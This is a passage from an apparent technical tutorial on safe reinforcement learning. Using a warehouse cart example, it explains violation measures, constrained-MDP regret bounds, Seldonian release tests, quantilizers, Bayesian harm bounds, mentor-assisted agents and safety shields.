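Disagreement between the critics is also an unreliable measure of their error, because they all learn from the same data and can all be wrong in the same way. If the cart makes its first ten crossings without a contact, every critic may learn a contact rate of zero. The standard deviation and the upper bound are then also zero, whatever the value of k.

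By contrast, after ten independent crossings with no contacts, the 95% statistical upper bound on the contact rate is 0.26, because a higher rate would produce ten contact-free crossings less than 5% of the time. With this bound, the cart could cross on 3.9% of its trips, and the actual contact rate would be 0.0039 per trip.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in a task called PointButton2, where the ensemble's bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. They attributed this to the rarity of costs in that task, which made them hard to learn. Designers most need a bound for rare harms, so they should treat the ensemble as a heuristic and check it against measured costs.

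### Three ways to count violations

Some algorithms provably limit violations while they learn, but researchers count violations in different ways. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures. Let πₖ be the agent's policy in episode k.

- Cumulative violation is the sum of Jc(πₖ) − d over all episodes. Episodes below the limit count as negative.
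- Hard violation is the sum of max(0, Jc(πₖ) − d), which ignores episodes below the limit.
- Zero violation means that Jc(πₖ) ≤ d in every episode.

Under the Lagrangian method, the cart from the previous section repeated a cycle of one crossing round and nine detour rounds. The crossing round exceeds the limit by 0.09, and each detour round is 0.01 below it. The cumulative violation over a cycle is 0.09 − 9 × 0.01 = 0, so the cart appears to have kept to the limit. But the hard violation grows by 0.09 every cycle. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of cancellation because avoiding one collision doesn't undo an earlier crash.

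Even with zero violation in expected cost, a single trip can still end in a contact. Low costs at some steps can also offset a high cost at another step of the same episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) therefore adds up the excess cost at each step without allowing offsetting.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

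No algorithm can guarantee zero violation if it starts with no knowledge of what is safe, since its first action might be a dangerous one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume that the designers already have a safe policy π₀ whose expected cost d₀ is below the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses this policy until it knows enough to try others. In each episode, it does the following:

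1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs by averaging past observations of each action in each state.
2. Calculate an error margin for each action, √(Z/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. Z grows with the logarithm of the number of states, actions and episodes, so that all the margins hold at once with high probability.
3. Add a multiple of the margin to each reward estimate. This is the optimistic part, and it draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried.
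4. Add a multiple of the margin to each cost estimate. This is the pessimistic part.
5. If the pessimistic cost of π₀ is at least (d + d₀)/2, use π₀. Otherwise, consider all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and use a linear programme to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.
6. Run the chosen policy for one episode and update the averages.

Step 4 has to allow for errors in the transition probabilities as well as in the costs. The cart's estimate of the cost of a contact might be exact, but its estimate of how often people step in front of it too low. The multiple in step 4 is therefore 1 + HS, where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states.

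This caution can delay learning for years, even when the cart has only one state, one step and two actions. Suppose the warehouse plans ten million trips and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. Z is then about 22.6. The safe policy is the detour, with d₀ = 0, so the cart can't try anything else until the pessimistic cost of the detour falls below 0.005. That takes about 3.6 million detours, or ten years at 1,000 trips a day. The cart may then cross on about one trip in 1,900, and it raises this rate slowly as it gathers data. A designer who knows that nobody works along the detour could avoid the wait by building that fact into the algorithm, but the general method has to learn it.

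Researchers usually express the lost reward as regret, the total difference between the agent's reward and the best permitted policy's. In the table, K is the number of episodes, A is the number of actions and g = d − d₀ is the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost. The bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and all the guarantees hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | Upper bound on regret | Violation |
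|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / g | Zero |
| DOPE | H³ √(S²AK) / g | Zero |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / g | Zero |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³ √(S³AK) / g | Cumulative violation stays below a fixed total |

All four bounds grow with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. They are also larger when g is smaller. If the cart's known safe policy crossed on 9% of trips, g would be 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the bound would be ten times larger.

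*DOPE* (2021) is also optimistic about the transition probabilities. It chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition model that fits the data, while adding a margin to the costs. Like OptPess-LP, it runs a known safe policy for the first episodes, when the margins may be so large that no policy qualifies. Its smaller margin improves the regret bound by a factor of √S, or 10 for a task with 100 states. Yu and colleagues found that this margin can sometimes grow as data comes in, although the proof requires that it never does. They corrected it, and their own algorithm, DOPE+, uses a tighter margin that improves the bound by a further factor of √H. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a cost limit, so when g is proportional to H, DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of the best possible.

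OptPess-PrimalDual, which Liu and colleagues also propose, is for designers who know that a safe policy exists and know its cost, but don't have the policy itself. It tightens the cost limit at first and relaxes it as learning proceeds. Its cumulative violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes, but good episodes can cancel bad ones in that total.

Xiong and colleagues do not assume that any safe policy or action is known. Their algorithm treats every state as safe until the data shows otherwise, then works backwards to find states from which the agent might be unable to avoid an unsafe one. The agent breaks the rule while it learns, but the violation summed over individual steps grows only with the square root of the number of steps. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. If every unsafe state is clearly over the limit, the total stops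 growing with time.

These guarantees assume that the environment stays the same. Stradi and colleagues allow rewards and costs to change, and they bound both regret and hard violation by roughly √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C measures the total change. If new staff double the contact rate from 0.1 to 0.2 halfway through, C is 0.05T, so the bound allows violations to grow in proportion to T. An earlier result shows that no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than T when the environment can change without restriction.

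The algorithms in the table also count visits to each state, which isn't practical for a cart that steers by camera.

### Testing a policy before release

Designers can instead let the agent learn by any method and release its policy only if the policy passes a statistical test. Thomas and colleagues introduced this approach as high-confidence policy improvement in 2015, and in 2019 they extended it to a broader framework, Seldonian algorithms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces this history. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

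Pr( g(policy it returns) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is positive when the policy breaks the rule. For the cart, g could be expected contacts per trip minus 0.01. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes it, the algorithm has three stages:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, with confidence 1 − δ. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

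The split prevents the selection effect described at the start of this section. A candidate may look safe in the first part of the data by chance, but that chance doesn't affect how it looks in data that wasn't used to choose it.

Suppose the warehouse tests candidates on 299 trips and accepts only those without a contact. A policy with 0.01 contacts per trip has just under a 5% chance of passing, and a more dangerous one is less likely to pass. But a policy that crosses on one trip in twenty, well within the limit, passes only 22% of the time. The warehouse would need a longer test to accept it more reliably.

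The guarantee depends on how the algorithm calculates the bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reserves the word "safe" for versions that use concentration inequalities, which make no assumption about the shape of the data. Versions that use a t-test or the bootstrap need less data but are only "semi-safe", because they rely on reasonable but false assumptions. In the cart example, a t-test can fail when none of ten test trips has a contact. The sample's standard deviation is then zero, so the upper bound is zero contacts. A policy that always crosses would pass such a test 35% of the time, although the stated error rate is 5%.

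The same method can keep reward from falling too low. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an application to digital marketing in which the user picks a minimum expected return and a confidence level. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a candidate policy only if a lower bound on its improvement over an existing policy is high enough.

Test data can be hard to get because the designers want to avoid running an unproven policy on real trips. They can reweight data from an earlier policy instead. If the earlier policy crossed on 5% of trips and the candidate crosses on 10%, each recorded crossing counts double. This fails if the earlier policy never crossed, because there are no crossings to reweight.

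Designers can also undermine the test by repeating it. If they test 20 policies separately, and each is just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they would have to divide it among the tests, allowing each only 0.25%.

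## Choosing actions cautiously when values are uncertain

The warehouse may lack both the many recorded trips that a release test needs and a reliable model of its work zone. The designers can still change how the cart uses its estimates to pick an action. It can give priority to a low estimated cost, a record of trusted behaviour, the worst plausible explanation of the data or advice from a person, instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

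### Lexicographic choice

In lexicographic choice, the agent keeps the actions with the lowest estimated cost, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward among them. A dictionary orders words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer near a parking spot. Stopping on the road would earn a reward of 100, and driving to the spot at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each breaks a rule. Driving there at 50 km/h would earn 60 and at 30 km/h would earn 40, and neither breaks a rule. The first step keeps only the two legal speeds, and the second picks the higher-earning 50 km/h. No amount of reward can outweigh a violation, so the designers don't have to calculate a penalty. If every action breaks a rule, the taxi takes the one with the fewest expected violations.

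In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove that their learning algorithms converge to policies that are best in this order. Before the estimates converge, though, noise can eliminate a good action, because the first step discards any action whose estimated cost is even slightly above the lowest. Suppose the warehouse has a second detour, longer than the first and worth only 5, where nobody works either. Both detours have a true cost of 0, but a cost critic might estimate 0.002 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The cart would then take the longer detour on every trip.

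Noise can also let a prohibited action through. After ten lucky crossings, the cart's estimated cost is 0 for both routes, so both pass the first step and the cart crosses because crossing earns more reward.

Alcaraz addresses the first problem by having the agent keep every action whose estimated cost is within a tolerance, δ, of the lowest. The table compares two routes at a time and shows how often each mistake occurs if every cost estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.03.

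| Tolerance δ | Cart discards the better detour | Cart keeps crossing as an option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% |

A larger tolerance makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. More data reduces both. With four times as much, each mistake would occur only 1% of the time at a tolerance of 0.05. Designers can also use upper bounds on cost in the first step, although these penalize permitted routes that the cart has rarely tried.

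The tolerance applies at every decision, so its effects can add up. A cart that makes 20 decisions on a trip and accepts an extra 0.01 expected contacts at each could add 0.2 expected contacts per trip. Earlier methods therefore limited the tolerance, or slack. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ignoring those limits removes the theoretical guarantees, though the resulting algorithm can still be useful in practice.

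Lexicographic choice suits a prohibition that no reward could justify breaking, as long as the difference in cost between prohibited and permitted actions is several times the error in the estimates. If the rule is discarding good actions, reward falls but measured cost does not, and retrained agents settle on different permitted routes. If it is admitting bad actions, the cart causes more contacts than its critic predicts.

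### Quantilizers

A quantilizer needs no estimate of cost. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for agents whose reward leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose reward doesn't depend on whether it causes a crash.

The designers supply a base distribution, which gives the probability p(a) that a trusted person or system would take each action. They also choose a fraction q. The quantilizer then works as follows:

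1. Rank the actions by estimated reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would exceed q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Choose at random among the kept actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1 this is imitation, and as q approaches 0 it becomes greedy choice among the actions in the base distribution.

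The third step divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore have a probability above p(a)/q. If c(a) is the expected cost of an action, and costs are never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

This holds even if the designers don't know c, and no matter how wrong the reward estimates are. An overestimate can move an action into the top fraction, but it can't make the action more than 1/q times as likely as before.

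Suppose the warehouse's drivers cross on 1% of trips and so cause a contact on one trip in 1,000. With q = 0.1, the bound is one contact in 100 trips, which is the warehouse's limit. The cart ranks crossing first, so the top tenth of the drivers' trips consists of the 1% that cross and another 9% that take the detour. The cart therefore crosses on one trip in ten and earns 6.3 on average. This is the best policy under the limit. The cart found it without estimating the contact rate, and would choose the same policy if it overestimated the value of crossing at 9,000.

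Ryan Carey's blog post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no other rule with the same guarantee as quantilization can earn more estimated reward. If a rule gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. An agent that stays within this cap earns the most estimated reward by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

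A simple approximation is to draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest estimated reward. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the same bound holds. The cart would cross whenever at least one of the ten draws was a crossing, which would happen on 9.6% of trips.

The bound multiplies the base's contact rate by 1/q, so the base has to be safe enough to begin with. If the drivers caused a contact on one trip in 100, the bound at q = 0.1 would be one in ten, no better than always crossing. Designers would need about 3,000 trips without a contact to be 95% confident that the drivers' rate is at most one in 1,000. If they train a network to imitate the drivers, quantilizing can multiply the network's errors too. When the drivers never cross, an exact quantilizer never crosses either, but if the network gives crossing a probability of 0.1%, the cart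 can cross on 1% of trips.

The bound also applies only to the choice that the agent quantilizes. Suppose a contact occurs only when a driver both cuts a corner and speeds up, and drivers do each independently on one trip in 100, so they do both on one trip in 10,000. A cart that ranks both moves highly and quantilizes them separately with q = 0.1 does each on one trip in ten and both on one trip in 100, which is 100 times the drivers' rate. If the cart quantilized whole trips, the rate could rise at most tenfold.

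Quantilizing over whole trips may still be unsafe, because harm can build up across trips. Suppose the floor gives way after 50 crossings in a day. In 1,000 trips a day, drivers cross about ten times and almost never reach 50, but the quantilizing cart crosses about 100 times and reaches 50 every day.

Carey's post adds that quantilizing is right only for some kinds of hidden effects. If hidden losses have a known maximum, picking the best action every time may be better. If the base behaviour also has hidden benefits, the quantilizer may lose them. For example, drivers might clear fallen pallets on their slower trips, which rank too low for the top tenth. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base behaviour keeps a guarantee.

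A quantilizer suits designers who have a long record of safe behaviour for the agent to imitate but can't list every harm they want to avoid. A contact rate more than 1/q times the base rate suggests that the harm builds up over several choices, that the imitation is inaccurate or that conditions have changed since the drivers made their trips.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

Without a trusted base, designers can estimate how dangerous an action would be under each plausible explanation of the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use these estimates to reject actions at run time. Their method starts with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1,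 which gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose the cart considers three contact rates equally likely, and then crosses ten times without a contact:

| Contact rate per crossing | Posterior probability | Rate × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.4% | 0.014 |
| 0.1 (the true rate) | 29.2% | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 0.007 |

The average rate, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.05, half the true rate. For a more cautious estimate, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm in their first theorem, which here is the true theory. They prove that after enough observations, the harm under the chosen theory is always at least as high as the true harm. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and it requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. A cart that changes its policy as it learns doesn't produce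 such samples.

The second theorem drops that requirement. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then take the highest harm probability among the theories kept. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

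The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely lowers the true theory's probability by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. Because δ times the prior is more than α, the true theory stays among those kept, so the highest figure among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

With α = 0.5, the cart keeps only the first theory and estimates the contact rate at 0.02, below the true rate of 0.1. With α = 0.1, it keeps two theories and estimates 0.1. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The cart then keeps all three theories and estimates 0.3, three times the true rate.

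The theorem assumes that the list of theories is finite or countably infinite, that it includes the true theory, and that the prior gives the true theory some probability. If extra staff raised the contact rate to 0.5, none of the cart's three theories would fit and the bound would be too low. The designers also have to calculate the posterior accurately, which is rarely feasible for a complex environment. If they approximate it with a neural network, the agent may learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

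Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated choice among ten actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown pattern, one of 1,024 possible, determined which features counted toward the action's average reward. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each safeguard ran for 10,000 episodes.

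With α close to 1, the second theorem's safeguard rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that used the average harm across theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious bound is a better practical rule than the average. With equal priors on 1,024 patterns, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, which is at the end of the scale where the safeguard rejects almost every action.

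Even a safeguard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Taking 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of harm would cause an explosion 93% of the time, so designers have to set the threshold according to the task's length. The bound can also look reliable on average while being too low for dangerous actions, where accuracy matters most. With large α, it usually exceeded the true probability of harm across all actions, but it usually fell short for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

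The method suits designers who can list the plausible explanations and calculate with them. If the safeguard is too lax, accepted actions will cause more harm than their bounds allow, so designers should check the riskiest accepted actions separately. A safeguard that is too strict leaves the agent with few or no actions, and this may persist because a cart that never crosses collects no evidence that crossing has become safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce this overcaution.

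### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent with a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. The agent gathers its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.

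With a penalty of 40 per contact, crossing is worth 8.2, 5 or −3 under the three contact rates above. At β = 0.95, the cart uses the two most probable rates. Crossing is worth 5 under the worse of these, so the cart takes the detour. At β = 0.5, it uses only the lowest rate and crosses.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks when the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin. It also asks when its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible in Cohen and Hutter's setting. The agent is therefore most likely to ask when the mentor might know a much better way to act.

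Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can even outperform a mentor who flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it ends up choosing the first more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks first.

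Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the cart entering the zone while someone is in it. The probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The constant c relates w to the prior probability of a second model, which is identical except that all rewards are zero once the event has happened. The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so the agent cannot use data from before then to tell them apart. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model. Causing the event would then have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

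The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to represent it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.99995. The theorem also stops applying to an event once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it. The agent is also idealised, because nobody can do its calculations in a complex environment.

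Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no Bayesian calculations and state how fast the agent's need for help declines. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. They calculate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

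Their central assumption is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough on its own. If the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, its regret can approach 1, which means that the mentor is safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This can happen when the situations fall into many small groups and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the risks compound over many steps.

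The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows a sufficiently simple set of policies that includes the mentor's. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps. On the other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy proposes only if the mentor took the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

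If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, the bounds are, apart from constants and logarithms:

- regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
- number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps and n = 1, these come to 0.01 and 100,000, or one question every ten steps. For n = 10, they come to 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent might ask on 72% of steps and still have a weak guarantee. These figures are rough because of the omitted factors, but a cart that steers by camera would have a far larger n.

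The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is a driver who causes a contact on one trip in 1,000, that driver has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a contact, and a cart with almost no regret would have about the same chance.

Asking for help suits tasks where a mistake is irreversible and someone competent can answer in time. If the share of steps on which the agent asks doesn't fall over time, its measure of similarity between situations may be too strict, or the situations may be too varied. It is more dangerous for the agent not to ask when it should. The supervisor can look for this by reviewing a random sample of the decisions the agent made alone.

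Both theories assume that the mentor always answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group, and their users sometimes didn't reply. A rule that handed a decision to the user and then waited failed badly in those cases, because other people's plans depended on the answer. The paper replaces this rule with a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time and then deciding without the user. The warehouse's cart could similarly ask its supervisor, wait outside the zone and take the detour if no reply came.

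Scerri and colleagues' assistants chose their sequences by weighing the disruption of interrupting people against the harm of a wrong decision, and they acted alone more often when asking was more disruptive. If the cart applied this approach to a prohibition, it could cross simply because its supervisor was busy. Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid particular actions outright, and the warehouse would need one that forbids crossing without an answer.

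## Building a shield from a known model

A cart that asks before crossing needs a supervisor to answer. If the designers know what each of the cart's actions can lead to, they can instead work out in advance which are unsafe and install a shield that blocks them at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Its shields are absolute, meaning they enforce rules that no run may break.

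### From a rule to a safe region

Designers build an absolute shield in five steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, like the three-state one for the work zone.
2. Make an abstraction of the environment, a small model that keeps only what matters for safety. It has to include everything that could really happen, but it can leave out rewards and probabilities.
3. Combine the two. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton.
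4. Compute the safe region, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. At run time, keep track of the current state and allow only actions that are certain to stay inside the safe region.

The fourth step works backwards from the violation. Suppose the rule is that the cart must never touch anyone, and the way into the work zone is down a ramp too steep for the cart's brakes. The combined model has six states:

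| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Cross | Ramp |
| Junction | Detour | Side aisle |
| Ramp | Roll on | Zone |
| Zone | Drive on | Delivered, contact |
| Zone | Wait | Zone, contact |
| Side aisle | Drive on | Delivered |
| Delivered | Start next trip | Junction |
| Contact | None | Contact |

Start with W₀, which contains every state except "contact". Then repeat this step until nothing changes:

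Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ

In the first round, both actions in the zone can lead to contact, so the zone drops out. The ramp stays for now, because its only next state, the zone, was still in W₀. In the second round, the ramp drops out because it leads only to the zone. In the third round, crossing from the junction leads to the ramp, but the detour leads to the side aisle, so the junction stays. No state drops out in this round, so the algorithm stops. It always stops, because every round except the last removes at least one state.

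The safe region is therefore the junction, the side aisle and "delivered", and the shield blocks "cross" at the junction. The ramp is excluded, even though nobody works on it, because nothing can keep the cart out of the zone once it is on the ramp. If the warehouse fitted brakes that could always bring the cart back up to the junction, the ramp would stay in the safe region. The shield would then let the cart start down the ramp and make it brake before the zone.

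The main example in Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Combining these rules with the model of the tank gives 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill it. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. The agent's task is to save energy, which the model does not include.

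Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation of the rule, whatever the agent did next. A coarse model therefore produces a restrictive shield. If the warehouse locks its work zone at night but the model doesn't record this, the shield blocks crossing at midnight too. Recording whether the zone is locked would at most double the number of states in the model.

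### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent in effect learns in a different MDP, where the unsafe actions don't exist. Q-learning takes the maximum in its targets over only the actions the shield allows, so a very high estimate for crossing can't spread to earlier states. Any algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges here, as long as the agent's state includes the shield's. The cart needs the shield's state because the actions allowed at the same junction may differ depending on what the sensors reported earlier.

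A post-shield can also protect a policy that has finished training, and the policy doesn't need to know about it. During training, though, the designers have to decide which action receives the reward. Suppose the cart chooses to cross, the shield substitutes the detour and the trip earns 6. The cart should credit the 6 to the detour, the action it carried out. For the blocked crossing, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

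- Give it a punishment, such as −10. The cart then learns to choose the detour itself.
- Give it the same reward as the replacement. Both estimates then approach 6, and the cart has no reason to stop choosing the crossing.

With equal rewards, the cart is safe only while the shield is on. If someone removed the shield and the cart chose between the tied routes at random, it would cross on half its trips. Punishment makes crossing less likely but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, with or without punishment. If the learning software doesn't register that the shield replaced the action, it credits the reward of 6 only to crossing, and the cart might never learn what the detour is worth.

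The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If all of them are unsafe, the shield picks another action. It has to pick this action from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time, or the learner's convergence guarantee no longer holds. A ranking speeds up learning because the agent can update its estimates for all the rejected actions at once.

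### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulated task. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another moving agent. In the smaller world, it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the 9 × 9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15 × 9 grid. Only unshielded robots earned negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

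In the larger grid, only one shielded robot found the best route. It ranked three actions at a time and received no punishment for blocked ones. The shielded robots that submitted one action at a time or were punished for blocked actions settled on a worse route. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

The other tasks gave similar results:

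- A car learned to drive round a block using a deep Q-network. Its shield took 2 seconds to compute and received only the information that a wall was within 60 pixels on a given side. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not while it had enough oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented every violation and didn't change the agent's performance.
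- In the water-tank task, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The shield took less than a second to compute.

These results show that a small shield can protect a complicated learner, but not what happens when the shield's information is wrong. The grid worlds used exact models, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and depth from the simulator's internal state, while the agent had to work from the screen.

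### What can break an absolute shield

A wrong value estimate can't break an absolute shield, because the shield doesn't use value estimates. The cart starts inside the safe region, every allowed action keeps it there, and every state in the region has at least one allowed action. A bad estimate can still make the cart take a poor but safe route.

Errors in what the designers give the shield can break it:

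- **A wrong model.** The model might say that the brakes hold on the ramp, when in fact they fail under a heavy load. The shield would then allow the cart onto the ramp.
- **An omitted rule.** If the side aisle passes a fire exit and no rule mentions it, the shield lets the cart park across the exit.
- **A wrong reading of the state.** If the cart is already on the ramp but its sensors place it at the junction, the shield approves a detour that the cart can no longer take.

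A wrong model can also disable the shield. The guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, so if the cart observes something the model rules out, the algorithm counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. The shield therefore stops protecting people just when there is evidence that its model is wrong. Designers can avoid this by adding a fallback, such as stopping the cart and alerting someone whenever an observation contradicts the model.

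### Allowing a small probability of harm

An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. It therefore blocks even the one cart crossing in ten that the warehouse's limit allows. If every action carries some risk, the safe region is empty and no absolute shield exists.

A probabilistic shield limits the chance of harm. One simple version, the additive δ-shield, checks each step separately. It calculates each action's risk, meaning the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if its risk is at most δ above that of the safest available action.

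A shield can approve a series of small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose the warehouse limits the chance of a contact during a shift to 0.2, and sets δ = 0.1. If the cart crosses now and takes the detour for the rest of the shift, the risk is 0.1, so the shield approves the crossing. The calculation is the same on the next trip, so the shield approves that crossing too. The chance of a contact is 0.19 after two crossings, 0.271 after three and 0.65 after ten. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and shows that whether a risky action is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier.

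### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

For the shift, a shield could solve this by keeping a running total of risk. Heck and colleagues prove that no such bookkeeping works perfectly in every MDP. They consider two properties that designers would want:

- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of harm with the shield on is within the limit.
- Maximal permissiveness: if a policy is within the limit by itself, the shield never changes its choices.

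When the limit is zero, an absolute shield has both properties. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an MDP in which no shield has both.

Their main example uses a limit of 0.5. In warehouse terms, a dispatcher sends the cart to the north aisle or the south aisle with equal probability. Each aisle has a safe route and a risky route, and the risky route always ends in a contact. The cart has four deterministic policies:

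| Choice in the north aisle | Choice in the south aisle | Probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 |
| Risky | Risky | 1 |

The policies "risky in the north, safe in the south" and "safe in the north, risky in the south" are both within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield has to let the cart take the risky route in the north and in the south.

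Now suppose the cart's policy is to take the risky route in both aisles. If the dispatcher sends it north, the shield has the same information as it would under the permitted policy, so it must allow the risky route. The same is true if the dispatcher sends it south. The cart is then certain to touch someone, so the shield isn't safe. Blocking either risky route would prevent this, but it would also interfere with a policy that meets the limit.

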